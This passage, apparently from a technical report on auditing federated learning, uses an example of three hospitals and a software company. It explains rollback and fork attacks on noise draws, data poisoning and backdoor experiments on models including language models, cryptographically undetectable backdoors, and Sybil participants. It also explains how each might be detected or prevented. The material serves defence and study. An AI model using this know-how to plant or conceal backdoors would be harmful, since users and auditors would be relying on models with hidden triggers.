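The software company can make similar choices if the specification lets it decide which hospitals take part. Suppose any two of the three hospitals are enough for a round. Once the company has all three updates, it can run the aggregation program on each permitted group. In the earlier numerical example, without noise, the parameter starts at 2.0 and the hospitals' changes are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5.

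| Hospitals in A(1) | New value of the parameter |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.95 |

The company can test all four models on a favoured customer's patients, send out the one that performs best and withhold the records of the other three. The hospitals don't notice, because each trains only once. In the GPT-2 experiment, aggregation and model update together took about eight seconds per round, so the company would have time to do this every round.

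Repeating a round can also expose private data in systems where the server should see only a noised total. Eichner and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If the program draws fresh noise each time, the operator can run it repeatedly on the same data and average the results, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth after 100 runs. If the program reuses the same noise $z$, the operator can rerun it with a different group. The noised total of the three changes above is $0.0 + z$, and without hospital 3 it is $0.5 + z$. Subtracting the second total from the first gives −0.5, which is hospital 3's change. Eichner and colleagues therefore want proof of the maximum number of times an analysis can run.

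In VerifiableFL, the company already receives each hospital's noised change separately, so it learns nothing by subtracting totals. It could still try to get fresh noise by telling hospital 2 that its message got lost. If the hospital runs the noise program again, the company can average two noised versions of the same change. To prevent this, the hospital should resend the original file.

### Rollback and forks

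Hospital 2 can rerun round 1 even if the noise program records that it has already handled that round. The hospital copies the disk before the program runs and restores the copy afterwards. This is a rollback, which returns part of a system to an earlier state. In a fork, the hospital starts several copies of the program from the same state, and each copy behaves as if it were the only one. Operators also have honest reasons to save and restore state, such as recovering from a crash or moving a program to another machine.

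Encryption doesn't solve the problem. A TEE can seal its state, which means encrypting it so that only the same program can read it back. When the program later opens a sealed file, it can verify that it wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest one. An old state is therefore still authentic, as is a record that hospital 2 picked out of fifty.

The program could instead keep its state only in memory, but then a crash erases it and the run has to start again. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that clients cannot tell a real crash from a fake one. A server could tell the honest clients that it had crashed and secretly continue the run with clients it controls.

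### What the step record could add

The simplest addition is a challenge, a fresh random number issued at the start of each round that every step record must include. In Rizzini and colleagues' Sentinel system, the server sends each client a challenge with the global model, and the client's TEE signs the challenge together with a trace of the training. For the hospitals, the challenge would be another named input. It would prove that hospital 2 added its noise after the challenge was issued, so a record from last year's project would fail. But hospital 2 can use the same challenge in fifty runs. Even if a deadline limits how many it can do one after another, it can do more by using several machines at once.

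Another approach is to make repetition pointless. Before the run, hospital 2 chooses a secret 256-bit number $u_2$ and publishes its hash. Only then do the other parties publish a random number $v$. In round $t$, the noise program checks $u_2$ against the published hash and generates all its noise from

$$\text{seed}_t = H(u_2 \,\|\, v \,\|\, \text{run number} \,\|\, t).$$

Hospital 2 now gets the same noise however often it runs the program. If it could choose the seed alone, it would try many seeds in advance and keep one that gave small noise. The company cannot calculate the noise, because it doesn't know $u_2$. The step record would list the hash of $u_2$ and the value of $v$ as inputs. At least one contributor to $v$ must be outside any collusion, or the colluding parties could choose $u_2$ and $v$ together.

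A verifiable random function does much the same with a secret key. The key's owner computes an output for an input such as "run 7, round 1", together with a proof that no other output is correct. The record would include this proof. According to Rizzini and colleagues, two systems they surveyed, zkFDL and VerifBFL, use such functions so that auditors can confirm how a participant drew its noise.

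Making the seed depend on the update as well would reopen the loophole. Graphics processors can round differently from run to run, so hospital 2 could repeat T(2,1), get an update that differs in the last digit, and receive new noise. But if the seed doesn't depend on the update, two different updates from the same round would get identical noise, and anyone who received both could subtract one from the other to cancel the noise. The hospital must therefore release only one.

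A counter that can only go up reveals repeated runs but doesn't stop a hospital from benefiting from them. The noise program would raise the counter and put the new value in the record. If hospital 2's records have the value 41 in round 1 and 91 in round 2, the auditor knows that 49 runs are missing. The program has to raise the counter before it draws any noise. Otherwise, the hospital could look at the draw and switch the machine off before the counter goes up. An accidental crash also leaves a gap, so the parties need a rule for how many gaps to tolerate.

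Suitable counters are hard to find. Takagi and Hasegawa report that recent versions of Intel's SGX no longer have one. A TPM chip can keep a count, but the protected program cannot easily verify that it is connected to the TPM in its own machine rather than one that the attacker controls elsewhere. A hospital with two machines also has two counters, so the parties would have to register one counter per hospital before round 1, and the record would have to identify it.

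Several machines can keep the count together. Before D(2,1) starts, the noise program would report the start to machines at the hospitals, the company and a regulator, and include their signed receipt in the record. The machines would reject a second request for the same step. Takagi and Hasegawa compare several systems of this kind, including ROTE, Nimble and Microsoft's CCF. They object that these systems add complicated code inside the TEE and cannot recover securely if most of the machines crash at once. Majority voting would also fail against VerifiableFL's attacker, since three hospitals and a company can outvote one regulator. Every receipt would therefore need the regulator's signature.

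The parties could also use a public log for this. Hospital 2 would enter "starting D(2,1)", and the noise program would run only if given a receipt for that entry. If each entry contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can later remove the record of an abandoned attempt without being noticed.

The log's operator could still show different histories to different people. Hospital 3 might see a log in which D(2,1) started once, and the regulator one in which it started fifty times. The two versions can never merge again, because each new entry contains the latest hash of its own version and doesn't fit the other. Hospital 3 and the regulator discover the fork as soon as they compare their latest hashes, but until then it can continue indefinitely. Researchers call this level of protection fork-linearizability. According to Takagi and Hasegawa, it is the strongest available unless all clients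 agree on every step.

With these additions, the inputs in the record of D(2,1) could look like this:

```
"inputs": {
  "local_update":      "d370...8f6b",
  "run_number":        "7",
  "round_challenge":   "47c9...b310",
  "secret_commitment": "e21d...90aa",
  "joint_random":      "6f08...1c5e",
  "counter":           "hospital-2-noise, 41",
  "start_receipt":     "0b76...d5c4"
}
```

The hospitals wouldn't need all of these. For the noise step, the committed secret looks like the best choice, because a hospital that crashes can run the program again and get the same result. The secret wouldn't stop the company from choosing among groups of hospitals, since that choice doesn't depend on a random draw. The specification could remove that choice by requiring the company to include every hospital that logs the hash of its update before the deadline.

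### Randomly chosen clients as auditors

Repeated rounds are most dangerous when the noise in one round depends on the noise in earlier rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa study this case for large numbers of phones with one server. Their training method, DP-FTRL, adds the following noise in round $i$:

$$\zeta\,(C^{-1}Z)[i,:]$$

Here $Z$ is a table of independent Gaussian numbers with one row per round, the matrix $C$ determines how the rounds share them, and $\zeta$ is the limit on the size of each client's contribution. Sharing noise between rounds reduces the total amount needed for the same privacy guarantee.

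A simplified example with two rounds shows the danger. Suppose the noise is $z_1$ in round 1 and $z_2 - 0.5z_1$ in round 2, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have a standard deviation of 1. In round 1, the honest clients' contributions add up to 0.30 and $z_1$ is 0.80, so the server sees 1.10. The server then copies the state and runs round 2 from it 10,000 times, using only fake clients that send zeros. Each run returns a fresh $z_2$ minus 0.40. The average is very close to −0.40, so the server can estimate that $z_1$ is about 0.80 and the honest total about 0.30, with a typical error of 0.02.

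No honest client took part in the forked rounds, so none could notice them. Fixing $z_2$ in advance doesn't help either, because the server could run round 2 once with a targeted client and once with only fake clients, then subtract the results.

Takagi and Hasegawa's remedy is to make the server obtain permission from randomly chosen clients before each release:

1. At the start, a program in a TEE generates the seeds for the noise and an identifier for the run. All clients approve them, and the program names the first auditors.
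2. In each round, the server starts a new copy of the program and gives it the evidence chain. This is a series of signed entries, linked by hashes, that lists who took part in each earlier round and who audits next.
3. The program sends the auditors a fresh random number and the hash of the latest entry.
4. Each auditor checks the program's attestation report and the run's identifier. If it has never approved that entry before, it signs the number.
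5. When enough signatures have arrived, the program picks the next auditors at random and adds an entry to the chain. Only then does it combine the updates and release the noised total.

If the server starts a second copy from the same entry, the honest auditors refuse to sign. A corrupt auditor will sign as often as the server likes, so the protection depends on how many of them the random choice selects. Suppose there are $m$ auditors, $a$ of them corrupt, and each copy needs $\tau$ signatures. Two copies need $2\tau$ signatures. The corrupt auditors can supply $2a$ and the honest ones $m - a$, so a fork is possible if

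$$2a + (m - a) \ge 2\tau, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a \ge 2\tau - m.$$

If this happens with probability $p$ in one round, the probability that it happens at least once in $R$ rounds is

$$\delta_{\text{privacy}} = 1 - (1-p)^R.$$

Takagi and Hasegawa add this to the $\delta$ of the privacy guarantee. They calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the probabilities of a fork and of a stalled run below $10^{-8}$ each. The calculation assumes ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, with 10% of the clients corrupt and another 10% dropping out.

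For example, if 86 of the 129 auditors have to sign, a fork takes 43 corrupt auditors, who can sign one version with 43 of the honest auditors and the other version with the remaining 43. Random selection yields only 13 corrupt auditors on average, and the probability of selecting at least 43 is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ per round, or $5 \times 10^{-9}$ over the whole run. The paper's formula wrongly sets the minimum at 44, but with the correct minimum of 43, the probability in this example is still below the $10^{-8}$ limit.

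Requiring more signatures makes forks harder, but it also means that fewer absent auditors are enough to stall a round. The server also influences the pool from which the program draws auditors. If only half of all clients are available, every corrupt client may be among them, which raises their share of the pool from 10% to 20%. The program then has to choose many more auditors.

An audit requires little data transfer, with the client receiving 5,038 bytes and sending 64. Taking part in an aggregation adds 5,194 bytes received and 144 sent, not counting the update itself. With ten million clients, the average client would audit only 0.13 times in 10,000 rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa measured message sizes but not running time or battery use on phones, and acknowledge that checking attestation reports on many different devices could be difficult.

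Crashes are harder to handle, because the chain cannot continue if the program crashes after the auditors have signed but before it adds the new entry. One solution is to choose the next auditors before asking for signatures and store their names in encrypted form, so that a new copy of the program can resume. However, a server that extracts the key could read the names and keep crashing the program until it chooses auditors who suit the server, just as hospital 2 repeated its draws. Takagi and Hasegawa also describe a recovery method without a secret key, in which the auditors may sign a second time for a marked recovery step. This method is more complicated and fails if too many members of either of two successive groups of auditors are offline.

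The three hospitals could adopt only part of this scheme. As built, it needs an ordinary TEE, because the noise seeds must stay hidden from the server and an exclave would not hide them. Random selection also relies on a large group in which no attacker controls most of the members. The three hospitals can instead all sign every round, which would be impractical for ten million phones. The rule would again need the signature of an outsider such as the regulator.

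### Does VerifiableFL guarantee uniqueness?

In the cost comparison by Rizzini and colleagues, VerifiableFL is the only system with a figure for uniqueness (CL4). Uniqueness here means only that nobody can reuse evidence in another round or run, which is consistent with defining a record as proof of at least one execution. A noise record can meet this condition even if someone made fifty draws and kept the best one.

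The survey gives VerifiableFL too much credit even in this sense, because VerifiableFL's records contain no run number. The survey lists the overhead of uniqueness as 0.69 seconds, which matches the time Guo and colleagues measured for hashing 1 GB of data and signing the result. That operation ties a record to its data but not to a run. Rizzini and colleagues themselves suggest providing uniqueness with little overhead by including a fresh challenge from the server in each attestation report, but the VerifiableFL paper describes no such challenge.

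Adding a run number and a round challenge to every record would give VerifiableFL uniqueness in the survey's sense. To show that hospital 2 had only one result to choose from, the record of each step that uses random numbers would also need a start receipt, a counter value or proof that the hospital could not redraw them.

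## Deviations that leave approved code and graph shape intact

The hospitals' two-round run could pass every check described so far, with valid signatures and approved measurements on all nineteen records, hashes that connect as the expected graph requires, and added run numbers and receipts that rule out hidden repeats. Even then, the finished model could be harmful, or the doctors could be using a different model. A participant may have broken the agreement outside the recorded steps, in which case the auditor needs more evidence. It is also possible that everyone followed the agreement, but its requirements may be too weak.

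### Data poisoned before the commitment

Hospital 2 wants the model to understate readmission risk for patients who take a certain drug. Before committing to its dataset, it changes those patients' outcomes from "readmitted" to "not readmitted". It then runs the approved programs on the altered records. Every hash matches because the hospital committed to the altered records. Rizzini and colleagues point out that a client can poison a model even after proving that it used its registered data and trained correctly.

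If the specification requires accurate records, hospital 2 has violated it, but did so before the first recorded step. Hospital 2 has complied if the specification only tells each hospital to train on its own dataset, in which case the specification is missing a requirement that the records be accurate.

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* calls false labels dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and subtly changes the other data. An auditor who compared outcomes with insurance claims might notice the false labels at hospital 2, but would miss small changes to blood test results.

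*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) measured how much malicious clients can achieve by altering only their data and otherwise following the protocol. Ten clients spent 50 rounds training the last layer of a model that had already been trained centrally to recognise ten kinds of simple sketch, such as circles, stars and doughnuts. In one attack, the malicious clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white mark to a fifth of their training sketches and labelling those as doughnuts. The table shows how often the final model mistook circles, or marked sketches of other things, for doughnuts.

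| Malicious clients | Circles, plain averaging | Circles, FLTrust | Marked sketches, plain averaging | Marked sketches, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 12.6% | 0.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis chose a new set of malicious clients for each run. Relabelling circles worked with three malicious clients but not with five, because the three held 64% of all the circles and the five held only 21%. This fits an argument discussed in the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect. Dilution gives the hospitals only limited protection, because if hospital 3 treats most of the patients with a rare disease, it could mislead the model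 about that disease even though it supplies a tenth of the data.

The backdoor needed much less data. With three malicious clients, only 6.8% of all training sketches carried the mark. With plain averaging, the backdoor lowered final accuracy on unmarked sketches by at most 0.8 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

FLTrust, the defence in the table, requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, in this case 1,000 sketches. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to get a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then scores each client's update $\Delta_k$ by how closely its direction matches the reference:

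$$s_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights. If the hospitals scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, hospital 2's weight would be 0.2/1.0, or 20%, instead of the 30% it gets for its 300 patients. The number of patients no longer affects the weights, so a hospital would gain nothing by exaggerating it.

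FLTrust slowed the backdoor rather than stopping it. With five malicious clients, its success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. When all ten clients were malicious, the defence hardly helped, since it could only shift weight from one poisoned update to another. The experiment used one run per setting and a small model with most of its layers frozen, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

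### Poison that every hospital has collected

None of the hospitals has to be dishonest. Suppose all three buy transcripts of doctors' dictation from the same company, and an employee there has planted a trigger phrase in some of them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *ProtegoFed*, using language models that learn to answer questions. They divided the training data evenly among 25 honest clients and trained for 100 rounds. An outsider had planted a trigger in 10% of each client's examples.

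Without a defence, the trigger worked between 21% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of trigger. Defences that look for unusual updates mostly failed, because every client's update contained the same poison. For example, Krum, which keeps the update most similar to its neighbours, left the success rate above 90% in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhao and colleagues filter individual examples before training begins. Each client calculates how every example would change the model, then uses a frequency analysis of those changes to group the examples. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all teach the model the same response. A client with few examples can easily misjudge the groups, so each client sends the average of its largest group to the server. The server combines the averages that agree and returns the result, and each client keeps only the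 examples in the group that this result falls into. The filter found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in all 16 settings, with little loss of accuracy.

The method assumes honest clients and mostly clean data. A hospital that wanted to poison the model could run the public filter on its own data until it found poisoned examples that passed.

### How the audit limits a poisoner

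The audit still makes poisoning harder. *FedGuard* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which a client tampers with its update directly. The client might reverse the sign of every parameter, replace the parameters with random values or shrink them to get past a defence. The code and edge checks reveal all of these, so Hospital 2 can influence the model only through the records it gives the approved training program. It also has to choose those records before it sees $w_1$, because the auditor would notice if the dataset changed between rounds.

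The audit can also prove that the agreed defences ran. Guo and colleagues present this as VerifiableFL's contribution against poisoning, which the system does not try to detect itself. Without this proof, the software company could promise FLTrust and then compute a plain average to avoid the extra training. The auditor can catch this by looking up the aggregation program on the allowlist and checking that A(1) and A(2) list the hash of the agreed clean dataset as an input. The hospitals should choose that dataset together. If the company chose it alone, it could leave out patients like hospital 3's, and hospital 3's honest updates would then get low scores.

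Checking the filter would require extra slots in the expected graph for the exchange of averages and for each hospital's filtering step. T(2,1) would then have to take its data from hospital 2's filtering step. This would show that an honest but careless hospital had not skipped the filter.

### Data that is not what its owner says

Hospital 3 promises to train on records from 100 of its own patients from the past two years. It has only 40 suitable patients, so it adds 60 records from a public dataset. The audit does not detect this broken promise, because hospital 3 trains on exactly the data it committed to, and a hash cannot show where the records came from, how old they are or whether the patients exist.

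Such descriptions can have legal weight. Guo and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to state the type and provenance of their training data and how they obtained it. Step records can show that the data stayed the same, but an auditor must still trust the hospital's statement about where it came from.

A spot check would help. An auditor with legal access picks records at random and compares them with an independent source, such as insurance claims. The cleaned records contain no names, so the auditor has to pick from the original dataset, whose hash appears as an input in the record of C(3). Hospital 3 hands over the chosen blocks, the salt and the neighbouring hashes in the Merkle tree, which prove that the blocks belong to the committed dataset. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $m$ of them, the probability of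 finding at least one false record is about

$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

If 60% of a hospital's records are false, five spot checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 10% are false, thirty checks have a 96% chance, but if only 1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Spot checks therefore work well against a hospital that pads its dataset but poorly against one that poisons a few records.

The hospital's record system could also sign each entry when a doctor creates it, and the approved cleaning program could reject entries without a valid signature. This would stop Hospital 3 from importing public records unnoticed. But if a doctor entered a false diagnosis, the system would still sign it.

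### Approved cleaning programs that miss things

The hospitals' cleaning program removes names and addresses, but a note might read "the mayor's wife, burned in the fire at the bakery". The program finds no name and leaves the sentence in. All three hospitals have followed the protocol, and the program has no bug in the usual sense. The specification required them to run a particular program, and that requirement is easier to audit than one that nobody be able to identify a patient.

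The classifier that Guo and colleagues used in their cleaning test has the same limitation. It comes from IBM, whose documentation recommends a larger model for users who need better accuracy. The step record proves that the classifier processed the dataset, but it doesn't show how much abusive text remained.

Error rates for other classifiers suggest how large the problem could be. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested one on 4,000 online comments, of which 316 were toxic. The classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. Most of the missed comments were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation tools also perform poorly on hate speech that avoids the usual words. Neither study tested IBM's classifier, so its error rate could be quite different.

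How clients handle flagged text also affects the model's safety. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model across ten clients who did not know that their data contained harmful examples, which made up 40% of the total. Training on all the data raised the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed in a standard test from 10.8% to 30.8%. When a classifier on each client's device deleted the examples it flagged, the share was still 25.6%. When the clients instead used the flagged examples to teach the model to refuse, it fell to 14.0%. If the specification asked only for "removal of harmful content", a client could delete the flagged examples and still comply.

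The parties can reduce this gap by testing each cleaning program on data with known answers and publishing the error rates with its allowlist entry. An auditor could also inspect a random sample of the cleaned data.

### One party posing as several

So far the three hospitals have known each other. Suppose they now let small clinics join, and hospital 2 registers two clinics that exist only on paper. It gives each a copy of its own 300 records. The total rises from 1,000 examples to 1,600, and hospital 2 controls 900 of them, so its weight grows from 30% to 56%. An unweighted mean doesn't help, because hospital 2 now controls three of the five participants and would have a weight of 60%.

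In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. Suppose Hospital 2 joins the run as several clinics, each training on a copy of the same genuine records. The graph has the right number of branches, and the copies have different commitments because each clinic uses its own salt. The hardware signatures show that the steps ran on genuine chips, but one owner can have many chips. If the protocol requires participants to be separate institutions, Hospital 2 has broken it, but the audit as described checks only the participants' signatures, not who controls the participants.

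Fake participants also weaken other protections. Hospital 2 could use its clinics to outvote the honest hospitals in any defence that relies on a majority. If the specification requires at least two participants per round, hospital 2 and one of its clinics would meet that minimum.

Rizzini and colleagues find that none of the 13 systems they surveyed fully solves this problem. They suggest combining an aggregation method that tolerates some bad updates with verified identities, participation quotas, a financial stake or rules enforced by the participating organisations. Identities are easier to verify for hospitals than for millions of anonymous phones, because a health authority already keeps a register of licensed hospitals. If the authority certified one signing key for each licensed institution, the auditor could check every branch against that register. The authority would also have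 to state which institutions have the same owner, since hospital 2 might own two real clinics.

### A starting model with a hidden backdoor

The expected graph begins with the agreed hash of $w_0$, which identifies the starting model but doesn't show how it was made. If the software company supplied this model with a backdoor in it, all three hospitals would start from the correct file and the run would pass. The company may have broken its contract, but the recorded run contains no deviation.

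Testing $w_0$ may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, and gives two kinds of construction.

The first works for any classifier $h$ and relies on digital signatures. A patient record contains many numbers whose last digits hardly affect the prediction. Someone with the secret key can change those digits so that they contain a valid signature. The altered model checks for one:

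$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h(x)$ is $1$ for "high risk" and $-1$ for "low risk", so a signature reverses the prediction. A hospital that tried millions of patient records would see the same predictions from both models, because finding a single difference would require forging a signature. This guarantee applies only to someone who can do no more than query the model, since an expert who examined its weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

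The second construction withstands even that examination. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that passes the input through randomly chosen functions and then trains a classifier on the results. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the supposedly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, but not for deep networks such as GPT-2.

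The hospitals also cannot rely on their own training to remove a backdoor from $w_0$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive further training by gradient descent, the method the hospitals use. Adding random noise to each patient's data before feeding it to the model could disrupt the trigger, but only if the hospitals know roughly how large a change the trigger requires.

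These results are a strong reason to collect evidence during training. If nobody can recognise a backdoor in the finished model, the remaining option is to show that nobody had an opportunity to plant one. The evidence has to include the random numbers, because in the second construction the code and data are exactly as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. The hospitals could also record the creation of $w_0$, using an approved program to generate the model from a seed that all the parties contributed to. If they start from a downloaded model instead, they need records of how its maker trained it, which don't exist for most models.

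Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows why it is valuable to restrict a participant to approved code. The theorem covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor, labels $m$ examples with it and trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule, because it responds to the trigger inputs and ignores the others. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and also get a model that follows the rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in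 the text, and neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Complete records that also cover the random numbers would take control of both away from the hospitals and the company. Poisoning by hospital 2 could still do harm despite the theorem. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to find, and in a federated run would also need the other hospitals' data to repeat the training exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who design their training inputs around a secret, and hospital 2 could do that before it commits to its data.

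### A different model in use

After the audit, the company trains $w_2$ further on another customer's patients and installs the result at hospital 1. The run followed the protocol and its records are correct, but they describe a model that hospital 1 isn't using. The protocol ended with M(2), so the audit doesn't cover this change unless the specification also covers deployment.

Hospital 1 can detect this by checking the hash of the installed file against the output of M(2), the same comparison that exposes a tailored copy of $w_2$. It should repeat the check after every update.

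The comparison fails if the company has legitimately converted the model, for example by storing each number with fewer digits to make the model run faster. The company can record the conversion as another step, with $w_2$ as input and the smaller model as output. The hospital then compares its file with that output.

The model's hash may also leave out settings that matter. Suppose the hospital's software flags every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. If the company raises this threshold to 60%, the model file stays the same, but the software no longer alerts doctors to a patient with a predicted risk of 45%. The threshold should therefore be in a settings file with its own agreed hash.

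If the model runs on the company's servers, hospital 1 has no file to hash. The company could run predictions in an exclave and return a signed record of each one, containing hashes of the model, settings, patient's data and answer. This would prove which model produced the answer, but the company could read the patient's data.

### Data and updates used outside the run

The company receives six noised changes over the two rounds and can keep copies of them all. It could study them for information about patients or use them to train another model. The hospitals can do similar things. For example, Hospital 2 could build its own product from $w_1$, even though the parties agreed to use the model only for patient care. Such uses may break a contract, but the audit covers only the steps that led to $w_2$.

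The sketch experiment also tested what a server can learn from updates without interfering in training. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the server one client's update from a single training step on five drawings. With well-chosen settings, the server identified all the labels in the batch. For the hospitals, the labels would be patients' outcomes. When the server tried to reconstruct the drawings, it produced typical examples of each kind instead of the private originals. When it saw only an average over five or ten clients, its estimates of how often each label occurred were less accurate than assuming all labels were equally common. The clients added no noise to their updates, and training for many steps might leak more or less.

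The hospitals' noise limits what anyone can learn from the changes, whatever the company does with them later, but this limit applies to only one run. If hospital 2 uses the same patients in a second project, the privacy losses add up, so two runs with $\epsilon = 1$ each guarantee only $\epsilon = 2$ together. Neither project's graph contains the other, so neither shows the combined loss. Hospital 2 could track the total with a shared register of projects, but only for the projects that someone enters.

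More step records would not solve this problem, because they can prove that a step took place but not that nobody used the data for anything else. An exclave also does not stop its operator from copying what is inside. Preventing such uses would require making the data readable only by approved programs.

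## Enforcing an allowed graph before data can be decrypted

In Google's federated systems for Android, each phone encrypts its data before uploading it, and a key service releases the decryption key only to programs that the phone has accepted in advance. Guo and colleagues' VerifiableFL, by contrast, aims only to detect deviations. Hospital 2 can run any program it likes on its own patients' records, and the auditor finds out afterwards.

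Detection may be enough when the damage is a bad model, since the hospitals can discard $w_2$ and train again. It helps much less after a loss of privacy, such as an operator reading someone's messages, because an audit cannot undo it.

### Keys with conditions attached

In the design that Eichner and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, the key service is a program called the ledger, which itself runs in a TEE. A phone first fetches the ledger's attestation report, its public key $pk$ and an access policy $P$. The policy is a directed graph of the steps that may process the data. For each step, it specifies which program may run, with which settings, and how many times.

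If the phone accepts the report and the policy, it draws a fresh key $k$, encrypts its data with it, and then locks $k$ with the ledger's public key:

$$e = \mathrm{Enc}(k, \text{data}), \qquad u = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk, k; P)$$

The policy $P$ is part of the second calculation, so the ledger cannot unlock $k$ if someone has replaced $P$ with a more permissive policy. The phone uploads all three items and can then go offline.

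Later, a program in another TEE asks the ledger for the key and sends its own attestation report. Let $m$ be the program's measurement, $\theta$ its settings, and $n(x,s)$ the number of times that step $s$ has already used the data $x$. The ledger releases the key if the policy allows step $s$ on this data and

$$m \in L(s), \qquad \theta \in \Theta(s), \qquad n(x,s) < n_{\max}(s).$$

The first condition is the same allowlist lookup that VerifiableFL's auditor performs, but here it happens before the program can read anything. In every step but the last, the program encrypts its output before it leaves the TEE, and the next step has to request a key in turn. Google's ordinary servers move the encrypted files and schedule each step, but they cannot read the files.

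The phone therefore has to check only the ledger and the policy. It cannot check the later programs directly, because they may not start until days after the upload.

### A selection followed by a noisy sum

Eichner and colleagues illustrate access policies with a two-step graph. The first step selects part of the uploaded data. The second sums the selected values and adds noise, with $\epsilon \le 1$ and $\delta \le 10^{-15}$. Each step may use the data once, and the policy allows nothing else.

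Suppose phones upload lists of food purchases, and an analyst wants to know how many apples people bought. The ledger would respond to requests like this:

| Request | Key released? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on a new upload | yes | the policy allows this as the first step |
| Noisy sum directly on an upload | no | no edge leads from uploads to the sum |
| Noisy sum on selected rows, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-15}$ | yes | both values are within the limits |
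| The same sum a second time | no | the one permitted use is gone |
| Noisy sum on other selected rows, $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-8}$ | no | $\delta$ is too large |

The settings in the last row come from a sample query elsewhere in the same paper, and that query would need a looser policy. The analyst never sees the selected rows, because they leave the first TEE only in encrypted form.

The operator can still choose which uploads go into the sum. It could combine one real phone's upload with zeros from 999 fake phones, and the total would be the real phone's number plus the noise. The policy does not distinguish real phones from fake ones, so the user's privacy depends on the noise. If the program caps each phone's number at 3 and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 3, which gives $\epsilon = 1$, the average magnitude of the noise equals the largest number a phone can contribute.

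The ledger keeps its usage counts in memory, next to the keys. An operator who restarts it to reset the counts also destroys the keys, which makes the data unreadable. This protects against rollback, but an ordinary crash would also make the data unreadable. Google therefore runs several copies of the ledger in separate TEEs, which use Raft, a standard protocol, to agree on every change.

Google first used the design to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the earlier method took weeks. If the server looked at individual uploads, the earlier method guaranteed only $\epsilon = 10$ per phone per day, whereas the new one guarantees $\epsilon = \ln 3$ per phone per week. Leaving $\delta$ aside, $\epsilon = \ln 3$ means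 that one phone's data can make any given result at most three times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times for $\epsilon = 10$.

The ledger counted the uses of every upload, which became a bottleneck, according to the documentation of Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, the published code for these systems. The ledger's successor, the key management service, leaves the counting to each pipeline (a series of steps for one task) and stores only the result. Cheu and colleagues explain that one short statement, such as "all data before 2025-01-01 has no remaining budget", can often cover millions of uploads.

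### One program for every round

In 2026, Daly and colleagues described how Google uses the key management service to train Gboard's language models. Phones previously trained the model themselves and uploaded their changes to it. In the new system, they upload encrypted training examples, and Google's servers do the training.

This stretches the usual meaning of federated learning, in which the raw data stay with their owner. Daly and colleagues use a definition based on control, in which clients decide which programs may use their data and how those programs must anonymise the results. The new definition would not help a hospital whose rules forbid patient records to leave the building.

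The policy for a training run has a single step. In outline, it looks like this:

```
data 0:   phone uploads          (encrypted)
data 1:   recovery information   (encrypted)
data 2:   results                (readable by the operator)

program:  reads 0 and 1, writes 1 and 2
          text of the Python program
          expected hashes of the root binary
          expected hashes of the worker binary
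```

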